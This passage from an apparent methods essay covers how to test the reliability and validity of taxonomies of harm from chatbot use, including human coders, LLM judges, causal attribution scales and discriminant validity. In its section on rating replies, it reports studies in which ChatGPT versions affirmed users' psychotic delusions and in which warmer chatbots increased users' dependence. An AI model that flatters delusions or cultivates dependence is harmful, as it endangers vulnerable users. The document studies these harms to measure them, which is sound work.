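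Such discussions improve a codebook only if somebody writes down what the group decides. Suppose a coder asks whether a user who jokingly calls a chatbot "my wife" counts as emotionally reliant, and the trainer says no. The trainer should add that rule and the example to the codebook so that the next company to use it has them too. The trainer should also exclude every practice case from the reliability figures.

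If coders are undertrained, their disagreement usually declines over the first few dozen cases. Reliance on unwritten rules is harder to notice, because agreement looks good until someone new joins. Developers can check for it inexpensively by giving the codebook to two people who missed the training and having them code the same cases. If they do much worse than the trained coders, the developers should compare what the trainer said with the codebook.

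### Coding alone

Each coder should work without seeing the other coders' answers, a model's labels or the name of the company whose chatbot is involved. People who have already seen a label tend to look for reasons to accept it. Moore and colleagues withheld the model's classifications from the people coding the 560 messages, and Bentley and colleagues did not tell their clinicians which chatbot had produced a conversation.

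Even a coder working alone can change standards during a trial. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a coder who labelled how people talked to an AI during tasks and took a break partway through. On a code called Think Aloud, the coder's agreement with a panel of models was 0.40 for the first 65 messages and 0.67 for the remaining 85. The coder labelled the first 65 messages twice, and the two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.40 for Think Aloud and between 0.84 and 0.96 for every other code. The problem was therefore confined to one definition. Tiredness or carelessness would probably have affected the other codes too.

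A trial can detect such drift by repeating some early cases near the end without telling the coders. Bentley and colleagues checked agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the clinicians general feedback. Alpha was 0.81 after the first batch, 0.78 after two and 0.77 after all three, showing little sign of drift. But they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the feedback. If companies' staff will work for months without feedback, at least part of the trial should run that way too.

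### Calculating agreement before discussion

Once everyone has finished, the developers should save the answers and calculate agreement before the coders talk. After a discussion, the coders may agree because one of them is senior or persistent. Consensus labels are useful for later research, but they aren't evidence that the codebook is reliable. Nguyen's and Jiao's teams both calculated agreement first and settled disputes afterwards.

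Nguyen and colleagues report alpha separately for each code. The median was 0.76, and alpha was at least 0.60 for 34 of the 36 codes where they could estimate it. Median raw agreement, listed in their appendix, was 76.5 per cent. This is surprisingly low, because raw agreement on a rare code is usually close to 100 per cent. Divorce, for example, appears in one of the 12,726 user messages in the final data, yet its raw agreement is 33.3 per cent and its alpha is 0.66.

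Those two figures can't describe the same set of messages. For a yes-or-no code, chance agreement under alpha is never much below 50 per cent, so a raw agreement of 33.3 per cent could not produce a positive alpha. The most likely explanation is that the percentages cover only messages that at least one coder marked, although this isn't in the paper's definition of raw agreement. If so, 76.5 per cent is a much stricter figure than ordinary raw agreement, and comparing it with percentages from other studies would make this taxonomy look worse than it is.

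The missing codes are a bigger problem. Nguyen and colleagues could not estimate alpha for 13 of their 49 codes, all of them harms, because the final data contained no instances. These include isolation, depression and privacy violation, which a regulator would surely want to count. The final data contain only labels that most coders supported, so if one coder marked a code 20 times and the others always rejected it, that code would also have no instances. It would then drop out of the median despite terrible agreement. Nguyen and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

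Eight more harm codes, including divorce, had exactly one instance. The trial therefore tested the common signs of overreliance fairly well but barely tested most of the harms. The alpha of 0.71 for "sharing private life", based on 608 instances, is far better evidence of reliability than the alpha of 0.83 for "trust erosion", based on one.

Researchers also describe similar reliability values differently. Jiao and colleagues follow Krippendorff's convention that an alpha between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions, so they treat their findings about how the AI systems failed, where alpha was 0.67, as provisional. Nguyen and colleagues describe a median of 0.76 as substantial convergence. Two developers with the same results could therefore give a regulator quite different impressions, which is another reason to agree on thresholds before the trial.

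### Revising the codebook and testing it again

The disagreements are the most useful result of a first trial. Before any group discussion, each coder should write a sentence explaining their answer. The developers can then see whether someone missed a passage, needed information that the log didn't contain, or read an unclear rule differently, which is the only case that requires new wording.

Tabulating which labels coders confuse with each other also helps. Jiao and colleagues found the lowest agreement where coders had to distinguish improper from malicious use, or a breach of social norms from a breach of governance rules. A developer could merge such categories or add a rule for choosing between them. For example, the codebook might require evidence that the person intended harm before coders label a use malicious.

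Sometimes the structure of the form causes the disagreement. In VERA-MH, a single serious fault lowers a chatbot's rating on a dimension to "high potential for harm". Clinicians disagreed in 229 comparisons, and in 63 of them one chose "best practice" while another chose "high potential for harm". These opposite ratings may only mean that one clinician noticed a fault, such as a missing crisis number, that the other overlooked. Bentley and colleagues suggest recording every fault separately in future versions, which would show which faults the clinicians disagreed about.

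After revising the codebook, the developers need new cases, because coders remember the old ones and the new rules were written to settle them. They also need new coders. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example of testing without new coders. A group of volunteers at AIAAIC, which maintains a public database of AI incidents, developed nine types of harm with 69 subcategories. In nine rounds between February and April 2024, the group made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents and adjusted the definitions week by week. The paper acknowledges that nobody outside the group had tested the result.

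The group used software to calculate Krippendorff's alpha for each incident, and it expected the average to rise towards 1 as the taxonomy improved. The average could also rise because the same people were learning to think alike. A regulator needs to know which categories people disagree about, but an alpha for each incident only shows which incidents they disagree about. A thousand annotations of 39 incidents also can't provide much evidence about 69 subcategories, however many people contribute.

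A better retest would give the same fresh cases to some of the original coders and to a new group. If the original coders agree well and the new ones don't, the codebook still depends on things that only the original coders know. If both groups do badly, the revisions probably fitted the first set of cases too closely. The developers should decide in advance how many rounds they will run and publish the results of every round, because a category that passes on the fifth attempt may have passed by chance rather than because it improved.

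### When careful coders still disagree

Better wording can't resolve every disagreement between coders. One user in Nguyen's data asked a companion chatbot to tell a story about its "life as a spy". The researchers used this as an example of treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, but the user may just have been playing along, and the message doesn't show which. If coders had to answer yes or no, they would have to guess, and their disagreements would look like unreliable coding. The form should therefore let them answer "cannot tell". The developers should count and report those answers, since a coder could otherwise avoid every difficult case unnoticed.

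Coders can also disagree because they want different things from a chatbot. Jafari and colleagues had their three psychiatrists rate 360 replies on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and potential harm. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors, and they regard anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide than about those on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

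Agreement was lowest on boundaries, meaning how clearly a chatbot acknowledged its limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. Alpha was −0.20, which is worse than chance. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a chatbot deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be providing therapy.

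These psychiatrists differed in a consistent direction and could explain why, whereas careless coders contradict their own earlier answers and err in both directions. Adding more psychiatrists or averaging their scores would therefore not settle what the standard should be. Jafari and colleagues conclude that some of these differences are irreducible conflicts of values. They had only three raters, so nobody knows how common each view is among psychiatrists. The correlations may also be low partly because the replies were similar, since the measure falls when there is little real variation to detect.

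A regulator can resolve the dispute over boundaries by having coders answer two factual questions, whether the chatbot said it was an AI and whether it suggested professional help. Both psychiatrists could probably give the same answers. The regulator then decides openly which of the two it requires. VERA-MH similarly classifies a failure to remind users that they are talking to an AI as "suboptimal but low potential for harm", so its clinicians didn't have to decide how much such a reminder mattered.

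This may be one reason why Bentley's clinicians reached an alpha of 0.77 and Jafari's psychiatrists agreed far less. Bentley's clinicians also shared an employer and received feedback during the study, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the criteria. Detailed criteria can produce agreement among coders while their profession remains divided. A regulator that adopts such criteria takes a side in that dispute, and should ask people who hold other views to review the choice.

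Experts also differ when a company consults many of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes psychiatrists and psychologists reviewing more than 1,800 replies about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance, and agreeing 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a reply was desirable. These figures appear to be raw agreement. If half of the replies were undesirable, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, but if only a fifth were, it would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations, so the clinicians might well agree more often on ordinary ones.

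When coders still disagree, the agency should keep every coder's answer instead of only the majority's. A single label doesn't show whether all three coders called a case harmful or only two did. For enforcement, the agency might act only on unanimous cases and send the others to a panel.

### Checking an LLM judge against people

A company with millions of conversations will use an LLM judge, because it can't pay people to read them all. The judge needs its own trial, in which developers compare its labels with those of human coders whose reliability they have already measured. They must use test cases that played no part in writing or adjusting the judge's instructions. They should report results for each category, including how many of the human-marked cases the judge found and how many of its flags people confirmed.

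VERA-MH has some of the strongest results. When GPT-4o served as the judge, its alpha against the clinicians' majority ratings was 0.81, compared with 0.77 among the clinicians. A majority rating contains less random error than one person's and is easier to match, so the higher alpha doesn't mean the judge was better than a clinician. When Bentley and colleagues added the judge to the individual clinicians as another rater, overall alpha was almost unchanged at 0.76, so the judge was about as consistent with the clinicians as they were with each other.

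Overall agreement doesn't show how often the judges missed serious cases. Depending on the model, they found between 82 and 90 of the 106 ratings of "high potential for harm" given by the clinicians' majority, so they missed 15 to 23 per cent. Bentley and colleagues used simulated users, and the clinicians saw no suicide risk in only 14 per cent of their ratings. The results therefore can't predict how often the judges would raise false alarms in ordinary use, where most people are asking about things like recipes or homework.

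Results can vary even more between categories. Reese and colleagues compared three judges with the consensus of their two human raters and found kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56. A majority vote of the three, which they call a jury, reached 0.74. The jury was almost perfect at recognising when a reply failed to suggest professional help, with a kappa of 0.97, but it reached only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the user's delusion. A regulator concerned about delusion reinforcement would learn very little from the overall figure. A majority vote also can't correct mistakes that most of the models share.

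A judge model can call nearly everything harmful and still have high raw agreement with experts. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests chatbots acting as counsellors, compared a model's verdicts on 100 dialogues with those of two experts. Agreement was between 78 and 87 per cent, and the judge found more than 91 per cent of the dialogues that the experts considered harmful, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The paper describes this alignment as strong. Figures like these would arise if the experts called 85 dialogues harmful and the judge caught 79 of them, but also flagged 9 of the 15 safe ones. Those false alarms would be a serious problem for a company that interrupts users whenever the judge flags harm.

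Moore and colleagues' model judge had a kappa of 0.57 against the human majority on their 560 messages. Because suicidal and violent thoughts are sensitive, two researchers also read every message the model flagged for either one. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. Without that review, the reported number of messages with violent thoughts would have been more than 60 per cent too high.

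Nobody read all the unflagged messages, so the true totals could be higher. For codes about harm, the team had set a strict threshold to reduce false alarms, which tends to increase misses. The ten random messages per code were unlikely to reveal these misses. The model flagged suicidal thoughts about once in every 4,800 messages, so a random sample of ten would almost certainly contain none. A better check would draw several hundred messages that scored just below the threshold and a larger random sample of the rest.

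The same caution applies to detectors that developers test on enriched data. Nguyen and colleagues evaluated theirs on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour. For their best detector of users sharing their private lives, 79 per cent of flags were correct. In the full data, fewer than one message in 20 had that code. If the detector raised false alarms at the same rate there, only about 44 per cent of its flags would be correct. The true figure is probably higher, because half of the negative examples in the test sets showed other signs of overreliance, which are harder to tell apart from the target behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the published precision as an estimate for ordinary use.

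For the rarest harms, most of the flags raised by even an excellent judge will be false alarms. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.01 per cent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 100 in a million. A judge that found 90 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the other messages would produce about 1,090 flags, of which about 8 per cent would be correct. The company would need people to review the flags before it reported a total, and certainly before it contacted anybody.

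A judge that matches a human majority can also copy its mistakes. Suppose specialists would call 30 of 100 replies harmful, but ordinary coders recognise only the 20 obvious ones. A judge that agrees perfectly with the coders will have a kappa of 1 and still miss a third of the harmful replies. This is a concern for Reese and colleagues' study because its raters had no clinical training. The team plans to use clinically trained raters in future.

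To look for shared mistakes, developers can ask specialists who did not work on the codebook to label some of the cases independently. They can also include cases where later evidence established the correct label, such as a log whose author told researchers that the whole conversation was fiction. Cases where the judge disagrees with the majority are also worth reading carefully, because the judge is sometimes right.

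Agreement between models is a poor substitute for any of this. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), two models labelled transcripts, compared their answers and refined their approach to agree more. This helps clarify instructions, but high agreement afterwards is like agreement between coders who have discussed their answers. Consistency across runs isn't enough either, because a judge can repeat the same error every time. Each of Bentley's four judges agreed closely with itself over five runs (alphas from 0.92 to 0.98), but alpha across the four was 0.78.

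Companies also replace their models often, and a new judge may apply the same instructions differently. Before switching, a company should run both versions on the same human-coded cases and on a month of ordinary traffic. If the new judge finds 30 per cent fewer cases of emotional overreliance in that month, the next drop in the company's published figures may be due entirely to the switch.

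## Testing whether a category corresponds to real harm caused by AI use

Coders can agree perfectly on a category that has nothing to do with harm. Suppose a codebook defines "lunar overreliance" as any case in which a user first opened a chatbot during a full moon. Two coders could check the dates against a calendar and reach a kappa of 1, even though the category is unrelated to anyone's health. Emotional overreliance is a more plausible category, but a high kappa still wouldn't show that the people in it have been harmed.

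### Three accounts of validity

Researchers can check a pregnancy test within months by seeing who was pregnant, but they have no comparable way to check a measure of emotional overreliance. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) addressed this situation, in which no available standard fully captures the quality being measured, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from the laws connecting it to other things, at least some of them observable, and they called this set of laws a nomological network. Researchers use the network to predict who should score high on a measure and what should change the score, then collect data to test those predictions.

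"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a test that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, which would also fit a test of academic ambition. But the scores also match fraternity brothers' ratings of who is tense, are highest among patients with anxiety, and are almost unrelated to career aims. Together, these results make ambition an unlikely explanation.

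A network for emotional overreliance might predict that people in the category feel distressed during an outage, see less of their friends and fail when they try to cut back. It should also predict who doesn't fall into the category. If the category includes a programmer who uses a chatbot for work eight hours a day, it may be measuring use instead of overreliance.

When a prediction fails, the fault could lie in the category, the measure researchers compared it with, or the theory. Cronbach and Meehl also warned that people must accept roughly the same theoretical network before evidence can persuade them. If one agency takes overreliance to mean distress without the chatbot and another takes it to mean following its advice uncritically, a study that satisfies the first may be irrelevant to the second. *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* argues that few researchers have followed Cronbach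 and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. A correlation between a harm category and a questionnaire therefore gives little support to the category unless the questionnaire has itself been validated.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick extended construct validity to cover both how people interpret a score and what they do with it. By that standard, a category could be valid enough for research but not for suspending accounts. He also noted that a measure can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or can pick up something irrelevant to it.

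Suppose a company limits the accounts of users it classifies as overreliant, and relies heavily on hours of use to identify them. A blind woman who has the chatbot read her post and describe her surroundings could lose access because her hours of use reflect needs unrelated to overreliance. Messick would treat this consequence as evidence against the category's validity. If the limits instead upset people who really are overreliant, the classification was correct and the problem is with the company's policy.

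In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) objected that validity theory had become too concerned with correlations and meaning, and proposed that a measure is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A user may report feeling upset during a chatbot outage because she depends on the chatbot emotionally or because she had a deadline. To find out which, researchers could ask users how they arrived at their answers, or compare reports from an outage during working hours with reports from one at midnight.

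This objection is hardest to answer for broad categories. "Psychological harm" covers delusions, dependence and much else, so it probably doesn't name a single state that could cause anyone's score. On Borsboom and colleagues' account, it could hardly be a valid measure of one attribute. An agency could still use it as a heading for narrower categories that it tests separately.

### Valid diagnoses and useful ones

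Robins and Guze (1970), in *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*, proposed testing psychiatric categories with five kinds of evidence: clinical description, laboratory studies, exclusion of other disorders, follow-up studies and family studies. They applied the method to schizophrenia and concluded from the follow-up and family studies that patients with a good prognosis had a different illness, not mild schizophrenia.

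Most of this carries over to chatbot harms. Researchers can describe the typical course of a harm, replace laboratory tests with records from sleep trackers, and follow users over time. Excluding other disorders requires separate tests of discriminant validity. But family studies would have a different meaning. If people with chatbot-related delusions often had relatives with psychotic illness, this would suggest that they share a known vulnerability, but it would not show whether the chatbot triggered the illness.

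Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, criticised the five criteria for assuming that disorders are separate entities. A disorder could run in families and still merge gradually into similar disorders. They called a category valid only if it had a natural boundary. A category defined by symptoms has such a boundary if few people fall between it and neighbouring conditions or normality, a gap they called a zone of rarity.

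To look for a natural boundary between overreliance and ordinary use, researchers could score 10,000 chatbot users from 0 to 20 on signs of overreliance. If most scored below 5, a second cluster scored above 14 and hardly anyone fell in between, the data would suggest such a boundary. If the number of users declined smoothly as scores rose, researchers would have to choose a cut-off themselves, and lowering it by one point might add hundreds of users to the category.

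Emotional overreliance would probably fail this test, as most psychiatric diagnoses do. Kendell and Jablensky thought even schizophrenia could not yet be called valid in their sense. They still considered many such diagnoses extremely useful, because a diagnosis can provide information about a patient's prognosis or likely response to treatment. Doctors also treat high blood pressure, although no natural boundary separates it from normal blood pressure.

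A category's usefulness depends on who uses it and why. Kendell and Jablensky pointed out that schizophrenia may be an invaluable concept for psychiatrists but of little use to criminal lawyers. The taxonomy's developers should have to show that a category provides information the regulator needs. Requiring a natural boundary before a regulator could count a chatbot harm would be unreasonable, but if the developers find no boundary, they should admit that the cut-off is a convention.

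### Four tests for a harm category

These ideas lead to four tests. The table applies them to emotional overreliance.

| Test | Result that supports the category | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent measures of injury | People in the category sleep less and miss more work or school, according to records from outside the chat | They differ from other users only in hours of use |
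| Known groups | People who sought help to stop using a companion app are in the category much more often than contented users with similar hours | Both groups are in it equally often |
| Later outcomes | People in the category in January are worse off in June than others who were equally well in January | The difference disappears once researchers account for health in January |
| Changes in the AI | New cases become rarer after a company makes its chatbot less possessive | New cases continue at the same rate |

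The injury measures have to be independent of the coding. If a coder puts a man in the category because he wrote that he couldn't sleep, that message can't also count as evidence that the category is associated with poor sleep.

Groups expected to differ in harm should score differently on a measure of the category, but their scores should overlap somewhat. Cronbach and Meehl cite a questionnaire on attitudes to the church, which was tested by comparing churchgoers with people who didn't attend. Finding no difference would have seriously challenged the questionnaire, but a perfect match between scores and attendance would also have been suspicious, since some people attend for reasons other than their attitude to the church. Likewise, some people may seek help for their use of a companion app because their parents are worried, not because the app has harmed them.

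The fourth test is the most informative about causation, and companies make it possible whenever they change a model. In *EUDAIMONIA*, xAI's Grok models went from failing 67.3 per cent of checks for undesirable social behaviour to failing 13.8 per cent within 19 months, while models from DeepSeek and Qwen continued to fail around 60 per cent. The benchmark uses prompts that tend to provoke such behaviour, so these are not rates for ordinary conversations. If the behaviours cause overreliance, new cases of it should have declined more among Grok's users than among users of the other models. The comparison would need to account for people switching between chatbots.

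### Ratings of replies are not measures of injury

Most evidence about dangerous chatbot behaviour comes from tests in which nobody could have been hurt. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (JAMA Psychiatry, March 2026), Shen, Hamati and colleagues wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might send, and paired each with a control message of similar length and structure but without psychotic content. In August 2025 they sent all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT and received 474 replies.

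Two clinicians independently rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate. When they disagreed by one grade, Shen and colleagues used the more favourable rating, which made their estimate conservative. Gratzer, who reviews new psychiatric research on his blog, quotes one exchange in which the writer said a cosmic council had appointed them to guide humanity. ChatGPT called this an incredible and profound calling and suggested priorities.

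For the free version of ChatGPT, the odds of a less appropriate rating were about 26 times as high for psychotic messages as for control messages in the main analysis. A separate analysis of that version alone gave an odds ratio of 43. The ratio for GPT-5 Auto, the paid default at the time, was about 9 in both analyses. Odds ratios this large differ considerably from ratios of probabilities. For example, if 5 per cent of control replies had received a less appropriate rating, an odds ratio of 26 would mean that about 58 per cent of replies to psychotic messages had too, roughly 12 times the control rate.

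The clinicians did not know which version had produced a reply, but they could see the message it answered. The blinding therefore protected the comparison between versions from bias better than the comparison between psychotic and control messages, because a clinician who reads a message about a cosmic council already expects a problem with the reply.

The study is good evidence that these versions often responded badly to signs of psychosis. It can't validate delusion reinforcement as a category of user harm, because no users took part. Gratzer asks whether such replies would falsely reassure a patient or worsen symptoms over time, which ratings of replies can't show. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that the researchers next want to assess separately whether a reply recognises psychosis, avoids reinforcing it, acknowledges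 urgency and offers resources. That would make the ratings more precise, but they still wouldn't measure effects on users.

Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) that the relationship between expressed symptoms and real-world harm is nonlinear. Two people can write similar things in very different states of mind. Psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes those who say the least, while a patient with bizarre and disorganised speech may pose no risk to anyone. A user can also deteriorate through lost sleep and isolation even if each of the AI's replies looks harmless.

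If they are right, a regulator can't assume that twice as many alarming messages mean twice as much harm. A detector might rank a talkative user with strange but harmless ideas above a suicidal one who has almost stopped writing.

### Trials that measured loneliness and dependence

Several research teams have measured what happens to people who use chatbots for weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment most relevant to the fourth test, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of an AI model to create five versions that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have lived experience, while the coldest was formal and distant. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version and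 had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones increased separation distress, measured as sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points and reliance on the AI by about 3 points. Because users were randomly assigned to a version, the chatbot's behaviour is a convincing explanation for these differences. Users at first found the warm versions more engaging by 11 points, but this gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Users' sense that the AI understood them also declined over the month, while separation distress grew.

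Participants were most attached to moderately warm versions of the chatbot, not the warmest one. A regulator who counted expressions of affection could therefore misjudge which of two products produces more attachment. The experiment also offers stronger evidence about attachment than about harm. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health after four weeks of use, but this doesn't show that the chatbot harmed anyone. Feeling somewhat sad at the end of a conversation is also much milder than the distress that leads people to seek clinical help.

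*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, run by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier scores.

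The participants chose how long to talk, however, so the trial can't show that longer use caused these differences. A woman whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more for that reason. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as holidays or the season.

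Participants also used the chatbot lightly, for 5.3 minutes a day on average, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. After the first week, their average dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. A coder would probably put few of them in a category of emotional overreliance, so the trial's results mostly concern differences among people with little dependence. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which describes the wider project, identifies the dependence questionnaire as the ADS-9. Psychologists developed that scale to measure dependence on other people, and evidence that it works for that purpose doesn't automatically apply to dependence on a chatbot.

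*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a three-week trial with 183 participants. One group talked to Replika, and a comparison group played word games. The trial found no overall effect on social health. With about 90 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.4 standard deviations, so it may have missed smaller effects. People assigned to use Replika may also respond differently from people who seek it out.

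*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as a conversation with a human stranger did. In another study, daily texting with a randomly assigned person reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion did. Loneliness may fall in the short term while attachment grows, so a codebook shouldn't infer a user's attachment from their loneliness, or the reverse.

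The evidence on longer periods is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI and found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, which the researchers linked to less contact with other people. They surveyed 1,182 people at the start but only 439 about a year later. This dropout would make long-term use look worse than it is if people who had recovered and deleted the app were less likely to answer the second survey, or better than it is if the most unwell people dropped out.

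Trials like these can't test categories for rare and severe harms. If a chatbot caused delusions in one in 10,000 users each year, a four-week trial would need about 130,000 participants to expect a single case. It would also be unethical to expose vulnerable people to a chatbot to see whether they became ill.

For severe harms, researchers could use the donated transcripts and linked health records that Morrin and colleagues propose. Clinicians would file brief reports of suspected chatbot-related episodes, and the health records would show admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. A count of ill users only suggests harm if it exceeds the number expected from the rate among similar people who don't use the chatbot. For example, if a chatbot had 10 million adult users and 20 in every 100,000 adults had a first psychotic episode each year, 2,000 users would have one each year even if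 the chatbot were harmless.

### Judging whether the chatbot caused an injury

Evidence that a chatbot harms some users doesn't establish that it harmed a particular one. Assessors can agree that a man has delusions but disagree about whether to attribute them to the chatbot. Hudon and Stip's *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (2025) makes no causal claims, but it recommends a framework for AI-related psychiatric events modelled on pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for side effects.

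The Naranjo scale, which dates from 1981, is one of two methods that drug-safety specialists widely use to judge whether a drug caused a reaction. An assessor answers ten questions about the suspected reaction and adds up the points, with any answer of "unknown" scoring 0. A total of 9 or more means the drug was a definite cause, 5 to 8 a probable one, 1 to 4 a possible one, and 0 or less a doubtful one.

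The warehouse worker whose chatbot confirmed his theory about delivery labels is a test case. Suppose that in hospital he has no phone, takes an antipsychotic and sleeps properly, and his delusions fade within two weeks. Two assessors read the same file and ask whether the chatbot worsened his delusions.

| Question, in short | Yes | No | Cautious assessor | Generous assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
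| Are there conclusive earlier reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the event follow exposure? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve after exposure stopped? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return on re-exposure? | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the blood contain a toxic concentration? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
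| Did the severity vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Did an earlier exposure cause something similar? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **1 (possible)** | **7 (probable)** |

Three of the questions can't be answered for chatbots. Doctors can't ethically give the phone back to see whether the delusions return, there is no agreed definition of a placebo chatbot, and conversation can't be measured as a toxic concentration in the blood. Without points for these questions, the highest possible total is 9. If there are also no conclusive earlier reports, it falls to 8, which is too low for any chatbot to count as a definite cause, however strong the rest of the evidence.

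Other questions can be answered in more than one way. The worker improved after he lost access to the chatbot, but he also began taking medication. His sleep loss could be an alternative cause, as the cautious assessor assumes, or it could be how the chatbot made him ill, since he stayed awake to keep talking to it. This disagreement accounts for three of the six points between the assessors. In the log, his conversations got longer as his conviction grew, but the growing conviction could also have made him talk for longer.

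The WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, uses categories instead of points. Assessors rate the link between a drug and a reaction as certain, probable, possible or unlikely, based on the timing, other explanations and what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug. Two more labels cover cases that need more data and cases that nobody can assess. These would be particularly useful for chatbot harms, since many families will never obtain the chat log. The worker's case would probably be rated "possible", because the timing fits but his layoff and lack of sleep offer other explanations.

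A structured method can improve agreement between assessors considerably. When six assessors judged 63 suspected drug reactions, kappas between pairs ranged from 0.21 to 0.40 without the Naranjo scale and from 0.69 to 0.86 with it. Those figures don't carry over to chatbots, because all assessors would score the three unanswerable questions 0, which could raise kappa without improving their judgement about causation.

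A scale for chatbot harms could replace those questions with ones that assessors can answer from chat logs. They could check whether the user held the delusional belief before the first conversation, whether the chatbot introduced new parts of it, and whether the user's conviction kept growing on days without the chatbot. Drug-safety specialists rarely have such a detailed record of exposure. The scale's developers would then have to test it on cases with stronger evidence, such as medical records that show when the delusions began.

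Attribution needs its own reliability trial, with assessors who see the medical history as well as the chat. Suppose a second assessor confirms 90 per cent of the first assessor's findings of delusions and, in those confirmed cases, 70 per cent of the attributions to a chatbot. She would then confirm only 63 per cent of the findings that a chatbot had caused or worsened delusions. An agency should therefore publish the two judgements separately. It might report that 400 chatbot users had delusions, and that assessors considered the chatbot a probable cause in 30 cases and a possible cause in 150, and could not assess the other 220.

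## Testing whether a harm category differs from existing disorders

An agency that finds 400 chatbot users with delusions still has to decide whether they have a new condition or one that psychiatrists already diagnose. Discriminant validity is evidence that a category is distinct from others that people could confuse it with. A category called emotional overreliance would lack discriminant validity if it picked out the same people as a diagnosis of depression.

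### Comparing several traits and several methods

Psychologists usually defend a new measure by showing that it correlates with related ones. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a measure can also fail by correlating too highly with measures it is supposed to differ from. Their classic example is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its subtests, on remembering faces, understanding humour and recognising other people's states of mind, had an average correlation of 0.28 with each other but 0.33 with subtests of general mental alertness, even when the tasks differed in kind. The test therefore gave no sign of measuring a separate ability.

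Some correlations come from the method of measurement instead of the trait. In data from 1934 that Campbell and Fiske discuss, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Children who liked a classmate probably rated him highly on everything.

To test whether traits are distinct, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. For example, suppose chatbot users answer questions about their own AI dependence and internet addiction, and a relative of each user answers the same questions about that user.

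| | AI dependence (user) | Internet addiction (user) | AI dependence (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet addiction (user) | 0.70 | | |
| AI dependence (relative) | 0.35 | 0.40 | |
| Internet addiction (relative) | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The two measures of AI dependence should correlate substantially, and 0.35 is a modest pass. That figure should also be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither a trait nor a method (0.38 and 0.40) and those between different traits measured by the same method (0.70 and 0.65), but it is lower than all four. Campbell and Fiske found that most published measures failed the same-method comparison. They also wanted the traits to show the same pattern of correlations whichever method researchers used. Checking this requires at least three traits, so the researchers here would have to add one, such as loneliness.

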